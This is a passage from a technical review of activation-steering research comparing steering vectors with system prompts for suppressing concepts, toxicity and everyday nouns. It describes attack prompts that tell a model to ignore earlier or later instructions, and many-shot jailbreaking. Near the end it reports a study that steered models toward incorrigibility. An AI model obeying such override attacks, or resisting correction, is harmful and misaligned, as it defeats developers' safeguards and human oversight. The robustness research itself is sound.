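The weak layers are less of a problem for a developer who can compare layers before deployment, but they do count against the view that editing activations is robust in general.

Wu and colleagues explain prompting's decline by noting that better models follow instructions better, including an attacker's. The drop in the system prompt's score under attack mostly fits this explanation, at 0.07 on the 2B model, 0.36 on the 9B, 0.34 on the 12B and 0.50 on the 27B. Placing the system prompt after the user's request raised scores on ordinary requests but lowered them under attack. With this placement, the attack reduced the score from 1.220 to 0.320 on the 9B model and from 0.815 to 0.135 on the 27B. The example attack targets this placement directly, since it tells the model to ignore any instructions that follow.

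None of the prompts in this test was designed to defeat the vectors. An attacker who knew about the steering might search for wordings that bring out the concept through other directions in activation space. The results show that a vector withstands attacks aimed at a system prompt, which is a weaker test than attacks aimed at the vector itself.

The language modelling objective scored higher than RePS on ordinary requests in five of the six columns, but RePS scored higher under attack in five of the six. Wu and colleagues take this as a hint that RePS generalises better to different inputs. Their caution is appropriate because the comparison rests on 20 rules and a single random seed.

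### Rules that ordinary writing breaks

Suppression varied a lot between the rules. On the 12B model, Wu and colleagues found the vectors effective against emojis, exclamation marks and answers in a particular language, but less effective against the passive voice, the past tense and double line breaks between paragraphs. Their explanation is that the model seldom writes in the first group of styles unprompted, so the training examples for those rules differ more from its normal answers and carry a stronger signal.

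Another possible explanation is the way the scoring programs work. An answer gets the full concept score of 2 for a single past-tense verb on the past-tense rule, a single passive verb on the passive-voice rule, or a blank line between paragraphs on the line-break rule. Negation turns each 2 into a zero, and the harmonic mean then makes the whole score zero. To pass the past-tense rule, a model would have to avoid the past tense entirely, even when answering a question about history. A vector that suppresses a concept well could still fail these rules, as could a model that was never given them. The programs scored vectors and prompts the same way, so this probably affects the absolute scores more than the ranking.

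In one published example of a successful edit, the user asks in capitals for instructions on wrapping a present and wants the answer in capitals too. With the capital-letters vector subtracted at layer 22, the 12B model introduces its answer as a guide "using all capital letters" but writes it in ordinary mixed case. The model still repeated the request and only the formatting changed, so suppression does not imply that a model has lost a concept.

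### Many-shot prompts

Wu and colleagues also tried many-shot jailbreaking, in which the attacker fills the prompt with examples of the unwanted behaviour. For the hashtag rule, the prompt contains question-and-answer pairs on topics such as chess, laptops and public speaking, with hashtags at the end of every answer, followed by the real question. The longest prompts contained 200 such pairs. The attack relies partly on imitation, because a language model tends to continue the pattern of the text in its prompt, but the example prompt also includes an instruction to ignore any earlier or later instructions.

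This test covered only the 12B model, with the RePS vector. As the number of examples grew, the vector suppressed the behaviour much better than a system prompt placed before the examples, and about as well as one placed after them. Adding more examples did not further reduce relevance or fluency.

Because the prompts were so long, the program subtracted the vector only from the last 100 tokens of the prompt and from the generated text. The model therefore processed most of the examples unedited. The result suggests that suppression applied just before and during generation can hold up against a large amount of unedited text that pushes the model toward the concept.

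When the system prompt is placed after the examples, the model tends to repeat it, which is a drawback. In one sample, the 27B model starts its answer by explaining that it will stay in lower case and avoid capitals, and only then discusses wrapping presents. Wu and colleagues describe this as common with appended system prompts. A developer who wants to keep the restriction confidential has a reason to prefer a vector, which adds no text for the model to repeat.

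### The reverse test

*Towards Steering without Sacrifice* tests the reverse case, in which the vector promotes a concept and the user's instruction forbids it. GPT-4o mini rewrote the AlpacaEval instructions to include the ban. For example, a request for the best places to visit in the United States in November became a request for the same list without any reference to night-time. The paper uses the ordinary AxBench score, so a high score means that the model discussed the concept against the user's wishes. The results cover 50 concepts.

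A system prompt asking for the concept almost always failed against adversarial instructions. It scored 0.102 on the 2B model, 0.080 on the 9B model and 0.125 on Qwen2.5-32B, between 7 and 15 per cent of its scores on ordinary instructions. Preference-trained vectors added at every token scored 0.737, 0.847 and 0.925, only about 5 per cent below their scores on ordinary instructions. Text that overrides a prompt therefore has much less effect on an edit to the activations, both when the edit adds a concept and when it suppresses one.

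The two tests together also affect how to interpret prompting's lead on AxBench topics. On the same 9B model, a system prompt scored 1.447 when it banned the concept and the user requested it, and 0.080 when it requested the concept and the user banned it. The ban came first in one test and last in the other, so the order of the instructions can't explain both results. Models may give a ban priority over a request to include something, unless the user openly attacks the ban, as in the test with formatting rules. Or the concepts may fit so poorly into the answers that leaving them out is easier. Either explanation would mean that prompting has an advantage in a suppression test and a disadvantage in the reverse test.

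Unlike the suppression test, the reverse test also measures how much accuracy on other tasks the model loses in exchange for robustness. *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* reduced the factor after training and recorded both the score under the ban and the accuracy on the arithmetic test mentioned earlier, where the unsteered 9B model scored 93.0 per cent.

| Intervention on the 9B model | Score when the user forbids the concept | Arithmetic accuracy |
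|---|---|---|
| Vector at every token, full factor | 0.847 | 4.2% |
| Vector at every token, 80% of the factor | 0.512 | 20.8% |
| Vector at every token, 50% of the factor | 0.171 | 59.1% |
| Vector at four prompt tokens | 0.601 | 66.8% |
| System prompt | 0.080 | 88.6% |

Halving the vector's strength restored much of the model's arithmetic accuracy but removed most of its robustness. A plain instruction overrides a weak edit to the activations almost as easily as it overrides a system prompt, so the strength of the edit matters at least as much as the fact that it acts inside the model. The four-token version is a better compromise. It is more accurate than the half-strength vector and scores over three times as high on robustness, though still well below the full-strength vector.

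These side effects occurred with positive steering. Wu and colleagues did not run comparable tests of arithmetic or general knowledge with the negated vectors. Subtracting a vector strongly enough to withstand an attack may do similar damage, but neither paper measures this.

### Trained concepts only

Every concept in the suppression tests had its own training examples. The first test shows that suppression carries over from neutral training instructions to new requests that ask for the concept. The attack and many-shot tests extend this result to adversarial prompts, but only for the 20 rules. Nobody tested the vectors for AxBench topics against adversarial prompts, though those topics are closer to what a developer is likely to want to suppress.

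The tests also omit related concepts. A vector that stops a model from answering in Spanish might also stop it from answering in Portuguese, or from quoting a Spanish title in an English answer. The programs check only for the trained rule, so these side effects would not affect the score unless they made the answer irrelevant or clumsy.

*Steerable by Design* (2026) tests MANCELLE-3B, a language model built to be steerable, on 100 AxBench concepts kept out of every stage of its training, and uses 50 of them for attack prompts. The steering vectors used for comparison are still trained on examples for each of those concepts. The main evaluation measures positive steering, since the replies are meant to express the concept.

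## Removing toxicity compared with injecting a topic

On AxBench topics, a system prompt suppressed concepts better than a steering vector did. Macocco, Rodríguez and colleagues (2026) report the opposite for toxic language in *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning*. They tested prompting, fine-tuning and three steering methods on two tasks, which they call injection (making a model write about a topic) and removal (making it write less toxic text). Prompting and fine-tuning did better at injection, and steering did better at removal.

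### ITI, CAA and Linear AcT

All three steering methods learn from a set of source texts and a set of target texts. For injection, the target sentences are about the concept and the source sentences are about other things. For removal, the source texts are toxic and the target texts are not. Removal here therefore means steering towards non-toxic text, whereas suppression in the RePS tests meant negating a vector trained to add a concept.

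Inference-time intervention (ITI) trains a linear classifier to separate source activations from target activations, then shifts activations towards the target side, at right angles to the classifier's boundary. *Inference-Time Intervention* (2023) introduced the method to make answers more truthful, and applied it only to the attention heads (parallel units that carry information between tokens) whose classifiers were most accurate. Macocco and colleagues apply it to the outputs of the attention layers at the last token.

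Contrastive activation addition (CAA) is a form of the difference-of-means method. It takes the activation at the last token of each text, averages the differences between targets and sources, and adds the resulting vector to the activation at every new token. Swapping targets and sources only reverses the vector's sign, so steering towards non-toxic text with CAA is the same as subtracting a toxicity vector.

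Linear AcT, short for activation transport, comes from Rodríguez, Blaas and colleagues (2024), in *Controlling Language and Diffusion Models by Transporting Activations*. It treats each number in an activation separately. For each one, it sorts the source values and the target values, pairs the smallest with the smallest and so on up, and fits a straight line through the pairs:

T(a) = ωa + β

Suppose one of these numbers is 4, 5 and 6 in three toxic texts and 0, 2 and 4 in three non-toxic ones. The fitted line is T(a) = 2a − 8, which maps 4, 5 and 6 to 0, 2 and 4. A mean shift would subtract 3 from each toxic value and give 1, 2 and 3, which have the right average but half the spread. In the other direction, adding 3 to the non-toxic values would give 3, 5 and 7, two of which lie outside the toxic range.

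The fitted line can do harm when applied to values outside the range used to fit it. In the example, it would move an ordinary token with the value 1 to −6, far from both sets. For removal, Linear AcT by default changes only values within the range of the source texts, here 4 to 6, so it would leave this token alone. Like one-sided removal, this spares some text that lacks the concept. Rodríguez and colleagues note that the limit matters when source values are more tightly grouped than target values, as they typically are in removal. For injection, the fitted line in the example is T(a) = 0.5a + 4, which pulls values together instead of spreading them out, and Linear AcT by default applies it to all values. Removal with Linear AcT is therefore not injection with the sign reversed.

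The strength of the edit, from 0 to 1, sets how far each value moves towards its destination. At a strength of 0.5, a value of 6 in the example moves to 5 instead of 4.

### How the two tasks were set up

The injection task covers 60 concepts. Ten are categories, such as vegetables and sports, and the other 50 are members of those categories, five for each, such as carrots and skating. Another language model wrote 400 training sentences per concept. The test uses 1,000 responses to short neutral requests, such as "Describe a place", for each combination of concept, method and model.

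To remove toxicity, Macocco and colleagues took training data from RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of prompts and continuations, each scored for toxicity from 0 to 1. The source texts were 356 entries in which both parts scored above 0.875, and the targets were 379 entries in which both scored below 0.0275. Fine-tuning instead used 455 entries that pair a highly toxic prompt with a harmless continuation, because random harmless sentences don't teach a model how to respond to a provocation.

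The test prompts come from a separate collection, Thoroughly Engineered Toxicity (TET), which was designed to draw out toxic text but not to defeat these particular interventions. Removal therefore has to generalise to prompts from a different source. The study doesn't test the effect on related concepts, such as whether a steered model can still discuss racism or report an insult.

The models are Qwen3 at 0.6, 8 and 14 billion parameters and SmolLM3 at 3 billion. Each comes in a base version, trained only to continue text, and an instruction-tuned version, trained further to follow requests. An LLM judge gave each response marks from 0 to 2. To check the judge, the researchers marked a sample themselves without knowing which method had produced each text. They measured agreement with a kappa coefficient, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for no better than chance. Kappa was 0.856 for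 removal, 0.779 for injection, 0.620 for fluency and 0.456 for following the instruction. On removal, the judge and the humans gave the same mark to 172 of 200 texts and never differed by more than one point.

### The ranking reverses

When the task was to inject a concept, prompting and fine-tuning produced more relevant and more fluent text than the steering methods. When the task was to remove one, both scored below all three steering methods, often by a wide margin. Macocco and colleagues say their main patterns were generally consistent across models. Four of the six authors helped to develop Linear AcT, but the team judged CAA to have the best balance between effectiveness and fluency.

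The judge that scores removal is instructed to consider only toxicity and to disregard relevance and coherence, so a model that steering has reduced to repeating a harmless word would get a perfect score. AxBench's harmonic mean would give the same text zero. Some of steering's lead at removal could therefore come from incoherent text.

The study can't settle this because its fluency scores come from the injection task, and the judge's safety guardrails often stopped it from scoring instruction following on the removal task.

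In *Steering by Influence*, Dixon, Roberts and Quinzan (2026) used Linear AcT both to inject a topic and to remove toxicity, on a Gemma model with 2 billion parameters and a Llama model with 3 billion. They measured accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge with four options per question. On Gemma, injecting everyday objects at full strength lowered accuracy from 0.549 to 0.466, while removing toxicity lowered it only from 0.550 to 0.524. On Llama, injection lowered accuracy from 0.557 to 0.431, and removal lowered it from 0.562 to 0.517. Removal may have reduced accuracy less because non-toxic text is close to what the models write anyway. At least with Linear AcT, then, a model can be made less toxic and still keep most of its accuracy on MMLU.

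Removing toxicity can still reduce accuracy. Dixon and colleagues tried giving more weight to the training texts that contribute most to the model's representation of the concept. With this weighting, Linear AcT cut Llama's accuracy in the toxicity test to 0.276, barely above guessing. Toxicity on the TET prompts was almost the same as without the weighting. An LLM judge scored it at 0.195 with the weighting and 0.193 without, and a toxicity classifier scored it at 0.159 with and 0.166 without.

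### Repetition and perplexity

On base models, steering that strongly injected a concept also made the text less fluent and less responsive to the request. Much of the damage was repetition. With carrots as the concept, Linear AcT made SmolLM3 repeatedly write "If you are a carrot, then you are a carrot". Sprejer, Stanchi and colleagues (2026) describe a similar trade-off for feature steering, which substantially degraded model performance even when it controlled the target behaviour.

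Steering studies usually check fluency with perplexity, which measures how unpredictable a text is to a language model. Low perplexity is supposed to indicate natural writing. Macocco and colleagues computed perplexity with a separate model and found that its rank correlation with the judge's fluency marks was 0 across 48 averages, one for each combination of model and method.

Perplexity can be low for poor text and high for fluent text. A passage that merely repeated the word "carrots" scored 4.29, lower than a simple, well-formed description of the plant at 5.15. The question "What is the sound of the carrot?" is good English, but it scored 50.31 because it is short and unexpected. Fine-tuned models also scored badly for writing that was ornate but fluent.

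The type-token ratio, a much simpler measure, did better. It divides the number of different words in a text by the total number of words. The carrot sentence has 6 different words out of 10, a ratio of 0.6, and writing it twice lowers the ratio to 0.3. Across the 48 averages, the ratio had a correlation of 0.81 with judged fluency. Text length may explain part of this, because shorter texts tend to have higher ratios and the instruction-tuned models, which were more fluent, typically wrote less. The correlation also comes from the injection task, where repeating the concept is the obvious way to fail. A model steered away from toxicity might fail by producing bland but varied text, which the ratio would miss.

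This weakens some of the existing evidence on toxicity. *Activation Steering with a Feedback Controller* (2025) reports that a variant of AcT cut toxicity by a factor of up to 8.2, with perplexity comparable to that of other methods. If perplexity was measured on the generated text, that result would not rule out repetitive output.

A steered model can't lower its perplexity on a fixed text by writing repetitively. Dixon and colleagues measured this perplexity on Wikipedia text. Injection with Linear AcT raised Gemma's perplexity from 32.30 to an average of 91.18 across concepts, while toxicity removal raised it only to 32.43. Removal also did less damage to MMLU scores.

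### Weak effects on instruction-tuned models

Steering barely injected the target concept into the output of the instruction-tuned models. Concept scores were only slightly higher than without steering, and most of the text was indistinguishable from ordinary output, so fluency stayed high. Steering also removed toxicity less effectively than it did in base models, but still reduced it at least mildly. Within the Qwen family, steering was less effective at both tasks in larger models.

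Instruction-tuned models may resist steering vectors computed from averages or classifiers much more than vectors trained for their effect on the output and applied at a strength chosen for each concept. Macocco and colleagues conclude more broadly that instruction tuning makes models resistant to steering. But in the RePS experiments, Wu and colleagues used only instruction-tuned models, and their trained vectors injected concepts successfully on all of them, including one with 27 billion parameters. AxBench's difference-of-means vector, a close relative of CAA, did poorly on the smaller models in the same family.

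The training format may also have contributed, because for the instruction-tuned models the program presented every training sentence as the answer to "Tell me something", which is unlike many of the test prompts.

### Floors and ceilings

Removal usually has much less room than injection to change how often a model mentions a concept. In the tests by Dixon and colleagues, unsteered Gemma mentioned a given everyday object in 1.8 per cent of its texts, so injection could raise the rate by up to 98 percentage points. A perfect suppressor, tested on the same prompts, could lower it by only 1.8 points, and an evaluation might not detect so small a drop.

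There is more toxicity to remove when the prompts provoke it. On TET, the LLM judge rated 21.9 per cent of Gemma's unsteered texts as toxic. The table compares injection and removal at full strength. The percentages in brackets show how much of the largest possible change each method achieved, so 100 per cent would mean that every text mentioned the object or that no text was toxic. LinEAS is a later version of Linear AcT that fits the maps for all layers together.

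| Model and method | Texts that mention the object | Toxic texts on TET |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma, Linear AcT | 0.018 → 0.708 (70%) | 0.219 → 0.098 (55%) |
| Gemma, LinEAS | 0.018 → 0.544 (54%) | 0.219 → 0.083 (62%) |
| Gemma, weighted LinEAS | 0.018 → 0.584 (58%) | 0.219 → 0.073 (67%) |
| Llama, Linear AcT | 0.035 → 0.251 (22%) | 0.224 → 0.193 (14%) |
| Llama, LinEAS | 0.035 → 0.287 (26%) | 0.224 → 0.115 (49%) |
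| Llama, weighted LinEAS | 0.035 → 0.420 (40%) | 0.224 → 0.097 (57%) |

Injection looks stronger in all six rows when the change is measured in percentage points, but removal looks stronger in four of them when it is measured as a share of the largest change possible. Neither measure settles which is stronger, since the last few toxic texts may be much harder to prevent than the first few. Still, a large rise and a small fall do not by themselves show that a method is better at adding than at removing.

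A large relative reduction can mislead when the absolute change is small. On prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, Linear AcT lowered the share of Gemma's texts that a toxicity classifier flagged from 3.3% to 0.5%. This is a more than sixfold reduction, but the difference is fewer than 3 texts in 100.

A ceiling causes the same difficulty at the other end of the scale. Anderson, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Mitigating Dataset Corruption in LLM Steering*, steered three instruction-tuned models on corrigibility, a model's willingness to let people correct it. Difference-of-means vectors could make the models much less corrigible, but had a smaller effect when steering towards corrigibility. Anderson and colleagues attribute this to the models already being highly corrigible. They reversed the dataset's labels so that their main experiments steered towards incorrigibility,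 where there was more room for change.

Steering towards corrigibility can be seen as suppressing incorrigibility, which these models seldom show. A developer who ran only that test might conclude that the vector was weak, although it works well with the opposite sign. The limit may also lie partly in the models themselves, because the study's standard score is the difference between the logits of two answers, which has no fixed maximum, unlike a percentage.

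Suppression tests need prompts that elicit the concept, so their prompts usually work against the intervention, unlike the neutral prompts in injection tests. This difference in prompts could reverse a ranking of methods even if it made no difference whether the methods were adding or removing the concept.

### Why the studies disagree about prompting

AxBench found that prompting outperformed steering at injecting a topic. Prompting also had the highest suppression score in every RePS test on AxBench topics, so Macocco and colleagues' argument that its advantage seems limited to injection is too broad. Their study and RePS differ in almost every part of their design.

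| | Wu and colleagues | Macocco and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Concepts suppressed | Hundreds of narrow topics | Toxicity |
| Models | Instruction-tuned, 2B to 27B | Base and instruction-tuned, 0.6B to 14B |
| Prompting | A system prompt for each concept, sometimes with examples | One of ten general requests for harmless text, drawn at random |
| Steering | A trained vector at one layer, with the factor chosen for each concept | ITI, CAA or Linear AcT across many layers |
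| Test prompts | Requests that invite the topic | Prompts designed to provoke toxic text |
| Score | Absence of the concept, relevance and fluency combined | Absence of toxicity |

The quality of the prompts probably matters a good deal. Macocco and colleagues took their ten prompts from earlier work on toxicity. One asks for text like that of a peaceful and wise person such as Gandhi, and others forbid racist or sexist language. Averaging over random prompts measures how well a typical prompt works, not the best one. Macocco and colleagues acknowledge that a more sophisticated way of writing prompts might work better.

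Model type could also explain part of the reversal. A base model has not been trained to follow instructions, so a prompt influences it mainly as text to continue. This is enough for injecting a topic, because a passage that opens with carrots is likely to go on about carrots. It is much less reliable for a ban, because "Do NOT use language that is toxic, racist, or sexist" mentions what it forbids, and a base model may continue on that subject.

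The test prompts may matter too. In the attack tests described earlier, steering usually held up better than a system prompt when the user's text strongly opposed the intervention, whether the intervention added or suppressed a concept. TET prompts strongly encourage toxicity, while "Describe a place" does nothing to discourage mentioning carrots. This difference explains the reversal at least as well as a general weakness of prompting at removal. But it is only a partial explanation, because the AxBench requests also invited the banned topic and prompting still worked better, although an invitation is milder than an attack or a provocation.

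The best experiment for separating these explanations would give instruction-tuned models a carefully written system prompt against toxicity, test them on TET, and include relevance and fluency in the score. Neither study included this experiment. The studies provide even less basis for comparing fine-tuning, because Wu and colleagues tested only steering vectors and prompts for suppression.

Toxicity is the only concept that Macocco and colleagues tried to remove, so the reversal may reflect the nature of toxicity more than the effect of removal. Dixon and colleagues point out that the category includes hate speech, threats, sexism and racism, which have few words in common. A system prompt can name a narrow topic precisely, but a ban on toxicity leaves the model to determine what counts as toxic. Removing the 60 injected concepts, such as carrots or skating, would be a good comparison,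 but it would first require prompts that make a model write about them.

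## Removing everyday nouns with steering that switches on when needed

In *GAPS*, Fereidouni, Sajjad and colleagues (2026) tried to remove seven everyday nouns, including "baby" and "church", from the output of two small language models. Their steering acts only when the text seems to be about the noun. Steering that is always on also edits text with nothing to suppress, which can make the model worse at other tasks.

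### The cost of constant suppression

In *Controllable LLM Reasoning via Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering* (2026), Fang, Wang and colleagues tried constant suppression on an 8-billion-parameter model that writes out long reasoning before it answers. They had found an SAE feature that makes the model check a conclusion from several angles, for instance by re-solving the problem with another method. To suppress this, they subtracted the feature's direction at every token of the response. They tested the model on AIME24, the 2024 edition of a US mathematics competition, after selecting the feature on problems from earlier years.

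The habit fell from 13 to 9 occurrences per response, a drop of 31 per cent, but the average response also shrank from about 14,000 tokens to 12,000. Part of the drop may reflect the shorter responses. Per thousand tokens, the habit fell from about 0.93 occurrences to 0.75, a drop of 19 per cent.

Accuracy on AIME24 fell from 0.4667 to 0.4333, which matches a drop from 14 to 13 correct answers out of 30. Fang and colleagues don't state how many problems or runs the figures cover, but with one run over the full set, the difference is one problem, which is too little to show that the suppression did any harm. They call the experiment preliminary and suggest that suppressing a habit throughout may remove steps that are sometimes useful.

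The SAE in this study keeps only 50 of its 65,536 features active at any token, so the program was probably subtracting a feature that was inactive most of the time. Some methods that clamp SAE features avoid this by acting only where the feature is active.

Side effects can also depend on the sign of the steering factor. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* found that weak positive steering with some methods raised the 2-billion-parameter Gemma-2 model's MMLU accuracy. Reversing the sign eliminated those gains or turned them into losses. Side effects measured while adding a concept are therefore a poor guide to the side effects of suppressing it with the same vector.

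This is compatible with the symmetric rise in cross-entropy that Taimeskhanov and colleagues found. Training minimises cross-entropy but doesn't directly maximise accuracy on multiple-choice questions, so a step in one direction can improve accuracy while the opposite step reduces it. The signed test covered only one layer of one model and didn't measure whether the reversed vectors suppressed their concepts.

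### CAST: a threshold

In *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering*, Lee, Padhi and colleagues (2024) introduced conditional activation steering (CAST) to make models refuse some requests and answer others. When they added a refusal vector regardless of the prompt, a small Qwen model refused even to name two countries that use the euro. With CAST, the same model answered that question but still refused to write a story that glorified suicide.

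CAST uses two vectors. The condition vector c detects a kind of text, such as harmful requests, and the behaviour vector v is the steering vector itself. The update is:

h ← h + f(s)αv

Here s measures how closely the activation h lines up with c, and f(s) is 1 if s exceeds a threshold and 0 otherwise. In the basic formula, s is the size of h's projection onto c divided by the length of h. If c = (0.6, 0.8), the activation (2, 1) from the worked example at the start has a projection of 2 and a length of 2.24, so s is 0.89. The other activation in that example, (−1, 0), has a projection of −0.6 and a length of 1, so s is 0.6. With a threshold of 0.8, CAST would steer only the first.

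A search over many settings determines the threshold and the layer at which to check it. It also determines whether steering starts above or below the threshold, because layers can represent the same condition differently.

*C-ΔΘ* (2026), which uses the official CAST code, runs the check only while the model processes the prompt. That suits refusal better than noun removal, because the request usually determines whether the model should refuse. A model asked for a story about a train journey, however, may introduce a baby halfway through, after the check has finished. Fereidouni and colleagues instead describe CAST as checking the current activation at each generation step, so their results may not apply to the official version.

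### DSAS: a sliding scale

In Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering (DSAS), a classifier sets the strength of the edit at each token. Ferrando de las Morenas, Suau and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering*, train a logistic regression at each edited layer to estimate the probability, g, that an activation comes from unwanted text. If T(h) is the activation after ordinary steering, DSAS replaces h with:

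(1 − g)h + gT(h)

When the underlying method adds αv, the result is h + gαv, so a token with g = 0.9 gets 90% of the usual edit and one with g = 0.05 gets 5%. Unlike CAST's gate, this one never reaches zero, so a large steering factor can still shift unrelated tokens slightly.

The classifier is trained on activations averaged over whole texts, although it is later applied to single tokens. Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues chose averages because nobody has labelled which tokens make a text undesirable, and a toxic sentence may begin with harmless words.

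They also distinguish the text that the model should move towards from the text that steering should leave alone. For toxicity, ordinary safe text can be both. But a developer who steers harmful requests towards a few refusal phrases doesn't want to steer everything else there too. In that case, the classifier compares harmful text with a broad control set, and the refusal phrases only set the direction of the edit.

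### GAPS: two gates for each neuron

When CAST or DSAS steers a token, it applies the vector to every number in the activation. GAPS adds a further decision for each of these numbers, which Fereidouni and colleagues call neurons. Each activation has 2,560 of them in the Gemma-3 model they tested and 2,048 in the Qwen-3 model.

The steering vector is a difference of means that points from source texts, which contain the concept, to target texts, which don't. GAPS then applies two gates:

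- The separability gate asks whether a neuron carries information about the concept. It uses AUROC, calculated from the neuron's values in the source and target texts. With 700 texts on each side, the gate keeps a neuron only if its AUROC is below about 0.39 or above about 0.61. This set of neurons stays fixed.
- The posterior gate asks whether a neuron is expressing the concept now. It fits one bell curve to the neuron's values in the source texts and another to its values in the target texts. At each generation step, it lets the edit through only if the current value is more likely under the source curve.

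For neuron d, the full update is:

h_d ← h_d + α · g · s_d · p_d · v_d

Here g is the gate from CAST or DSAS, while s_d and p_d are the separability and posterior gates, each of which is 0 or 1. If s_d and p_d are both 1 for every neuron, the update is the same as in CAST or DSAS. If g is also always 1, steering is constant.

Suppose neuron A averages 3 in source texts and 1 in target texts, while neuron B averages 1.1 and 1.0. All four curves have a standard deviation of 1. The steering vector is then −2 for A and −0.1 for B. With α = 1 and g = 0.9, the results are:

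| Neuron and current value | AUROC | More likely under the source curve? | After CAST- or DSAS-style steering of every neuron | After GAPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, at 2.5 | 0.92 | Yes | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| A, at 1.2 | 0.92 | No | −0.6 | 1.2 |
| B, at 1.5 | 0.53 | Yes | 1.41 | 1.5 |

GAPS steers neuron A only when its value is typical of the concept. It never steers neuron B, which barely distinguishes the concept from other text.

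The gates control which neurons move but not how far. With α = 3, neuron A would go from 2.5 to −2.9, well past its target mean of 1. GAPS therefore makes fewer unnecessary edits, but it can still push the neurons it steers past their targets.

The posterior gate also assumes that source and target text are equally common, although most text has nothing to do with babies or churches. In the example, this assumption puts neuron A's cut-off at 2. If the concept appeared in only a tenth of texts, the cut-off would be about 3.1, and GAPS would no longer steer neuron A at 2.5. Fereidouni and colleagues suggest lowering the concept's assumed frequency where most text is benign, but they did not test this.

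### Seven nouns and a capability budget

The seven nouns are football, cloud, baby, church, book, flower and balloon. For each one, the researchers used 700 source sentences about the noun and 700 target sentences from the remaining concepts. The sentences come from OneSeC, a collection of sentences with words labelled by their meaning in context. The researchers tested instruction-tuned versions of Gemma-3 with 4 billion parameters and Qwen-3 with 1.7 billion. They made all the edits at layer 15. An LLM judge checked 1,000 completions per noun for references to it.

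Stronger steering usually reduces references to the concept but does more damage to the model's capabilities, so Fereidouni and colleagues compared the methods under the same limits on capability loss. Perplexity on Wikipedia sentences could rise by at most 5 per cent, and the average probability of the correct answer on MMLU could fall by at most 3 per cent. For Gemma, whose baselines were 16.06 and 0.586, the limits were a maximum perplexity of 16.86 and a minimum MMLU probability of 0.568. They tried a range of steering factors for each method and reported the lowest concept score within these limits.

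The noun columns show the percentage of the unsteered concept score that remained, averaged over the seven nouns. The toxicity columns show the percentage of completions that a classifier labelled toxic.

| Method | Nouns, Gemma | Nouns, Qwen | Toxicity, Gemma | Toxicity, Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 100 | 100 | 6.52 | 6.42 |
| CAST | 64.66 | 66.78 | 3.70 | 3.56 |
| CAST with posterior gate only | 46.36 | 61.83 | 3.06 | 2.16 |
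| CAST with GAPS | 49.45 | 61.35 | 2.14 | 2.12 |
| DSAS | 67.96 | 66.38 | 3.52 | 4.06 |
| DSAS with posterior gate only | 56.20 | 60.36 | 1.26 | 1.86 |
| DSAS with GAPS | 53.05 | 59.24 | 0.48 | 2.32 |

GAPS improved on CAST and DSAS in every column, but none of the methods came close to removing the nouns. Even the best result, on Gemma, left 46 per cent of the original score. On Qwen, GAPS lowered the remaining score by only 5 to 7 percentage points more than CAST or DSAS alone. The averages could also hide large differences between nouns.

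Most of the improvement came from the posterior gate. Knowing which neurons are expressing a noun at the moment is evidently more useful than knowing which ones can encode it. Using only the separability gate helped on Qwen but made noun removal worse on Gemma, where the remaining score rose from 64.66 to 69.88 per cent with CAST and from 67.96 to 71.28 per cent with DSAS.

A simpler gate, which steers a neuron whenever its value lies within 2.5 standard deviations of the source mean, did worse than the posterior gate in all eight comparisons. In the example, the simpler gate would still steer neuron A when its value is 1.2, because that value is plausible for the concept even though it is more typical of other text.

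Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues report that DSAS outperformed CAST at reducing toxicity while preserving performance. The results here show no consistent advantage for DSAS. Without GAPS, it did slightly better than CAST in two columns and worse in the other two. The single-layer set-up may have disadvantaged DSAS, which can scale edits separately at several layers.

### How much the toxicity result shows

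The largest improvement was in toxicity on Gemma. DSAS lowered the rate from 6.52 to 3.52 per cent, and DSAS with GAPS lowered it to 0.48 per cent. The test used 500 prompts from RealToxicityPrompts with ten completions each, so these rates correspond to 326, 176 and 24 toxic texts out of 5,000. The difference of 152 texts between DSAS alone and DSAS with GAPS is too large to be sampling noise.

Tuning doesn't explain GAPS's lower toxicity either. Fereidouni and colleagues chose the strictness of the separability gate on this same test, which might have favoured GAPS, but all five settings they tried gave toxicity rates between 0.40 and 0.70 per cent, far below the rate for DSAS alone. They then used the chosen setting unchanged for the nouns and for Qwen.

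The test prompts did not overlap with the 5,000 toxic and 5,000 non-toxic examples used to build the intervention, so suppression generalised to held-out prompts. But the test prompts and the examples came from the same collection, which makes this an easier test than moving from RealToxicityPrompts to the TET prompts described earlier.

### Where the nouns' test prompts came from

Fereidouni and colleagues do not state which prompts produced the 1,000 completions for each noun, so it is unclear whether the test used held-out prompts, or whether the prompts were likely to elicit the noun at all.

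The reliability of the percentages also depends on how often the prompts draw out each noun without steering, which the paper does not report. If the prompts were neutral, an unsteered model might mention a given noun in 2 per cent of completions, or 20 out of 1,000. That is close to the rate for everyday objects in the tests by Dixon and colleagues. CAST's average on Gemma would then correspond to about 13 completions, and CAST with GAPS to about 10. If the prompts drew out the noun 90 per cent of the time, the same percentages would correspond to about 582 and 445 completions, a much more reliable difference.

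Low counts would also make the choice of steering factor less reliable. For each noun, the researchers chose the factor with the lowest score within the budget. When scores are noisy, the lowest score is partly due to chance. This affects all the methods, so it probably distorts the size of the reductions more than the ranking of the methods.

### Damage the budget can miss

The capability measures are good at detecting the harm that constant steering does to unrelated text. They are less suited to conditional steering, which should do most of its damage where the concept appears. Neither Wikipedia perplexity nor MMLU measures the quality of the completions in the noun test, so a model that avoided mentioning babies by writing nonsense could score well on removal and stay within the budget.

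The budget can also penalise a method for working as intended. Wikipedia has many passages about churches, books and football. An intervention against one of these nouns should switch on in passages about it and make the real next word less likely, which raises perplexity.

The comparison above does not include constant steering, but Fereidouni and colleagues also plotted removal against capability at different steering factors. CAST and DSAS generally reached the same toxicity level with lower perplexity than constant steering. In the noun test on Gemma, strong constant steering sharply reduced MMLU performance, while the conditional methods kept it near the unsteered level over most of the range. On Qwen, however, CAST did worse on MMLU than constant steering at high factors, possibly because a method that edits fewer tokens has to make larger edits to achieve the same reduction.

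### Synonyms and related nouns

The LLM judge received a dictionary definition of each noun and was told that a text could refer to it without using the word. A completion about an infant should therefore count as a reference to a baby, so using a synonym should not improve the score. The paper does not report synonyms separately, so we can't tell whether the remaining references used the original word.

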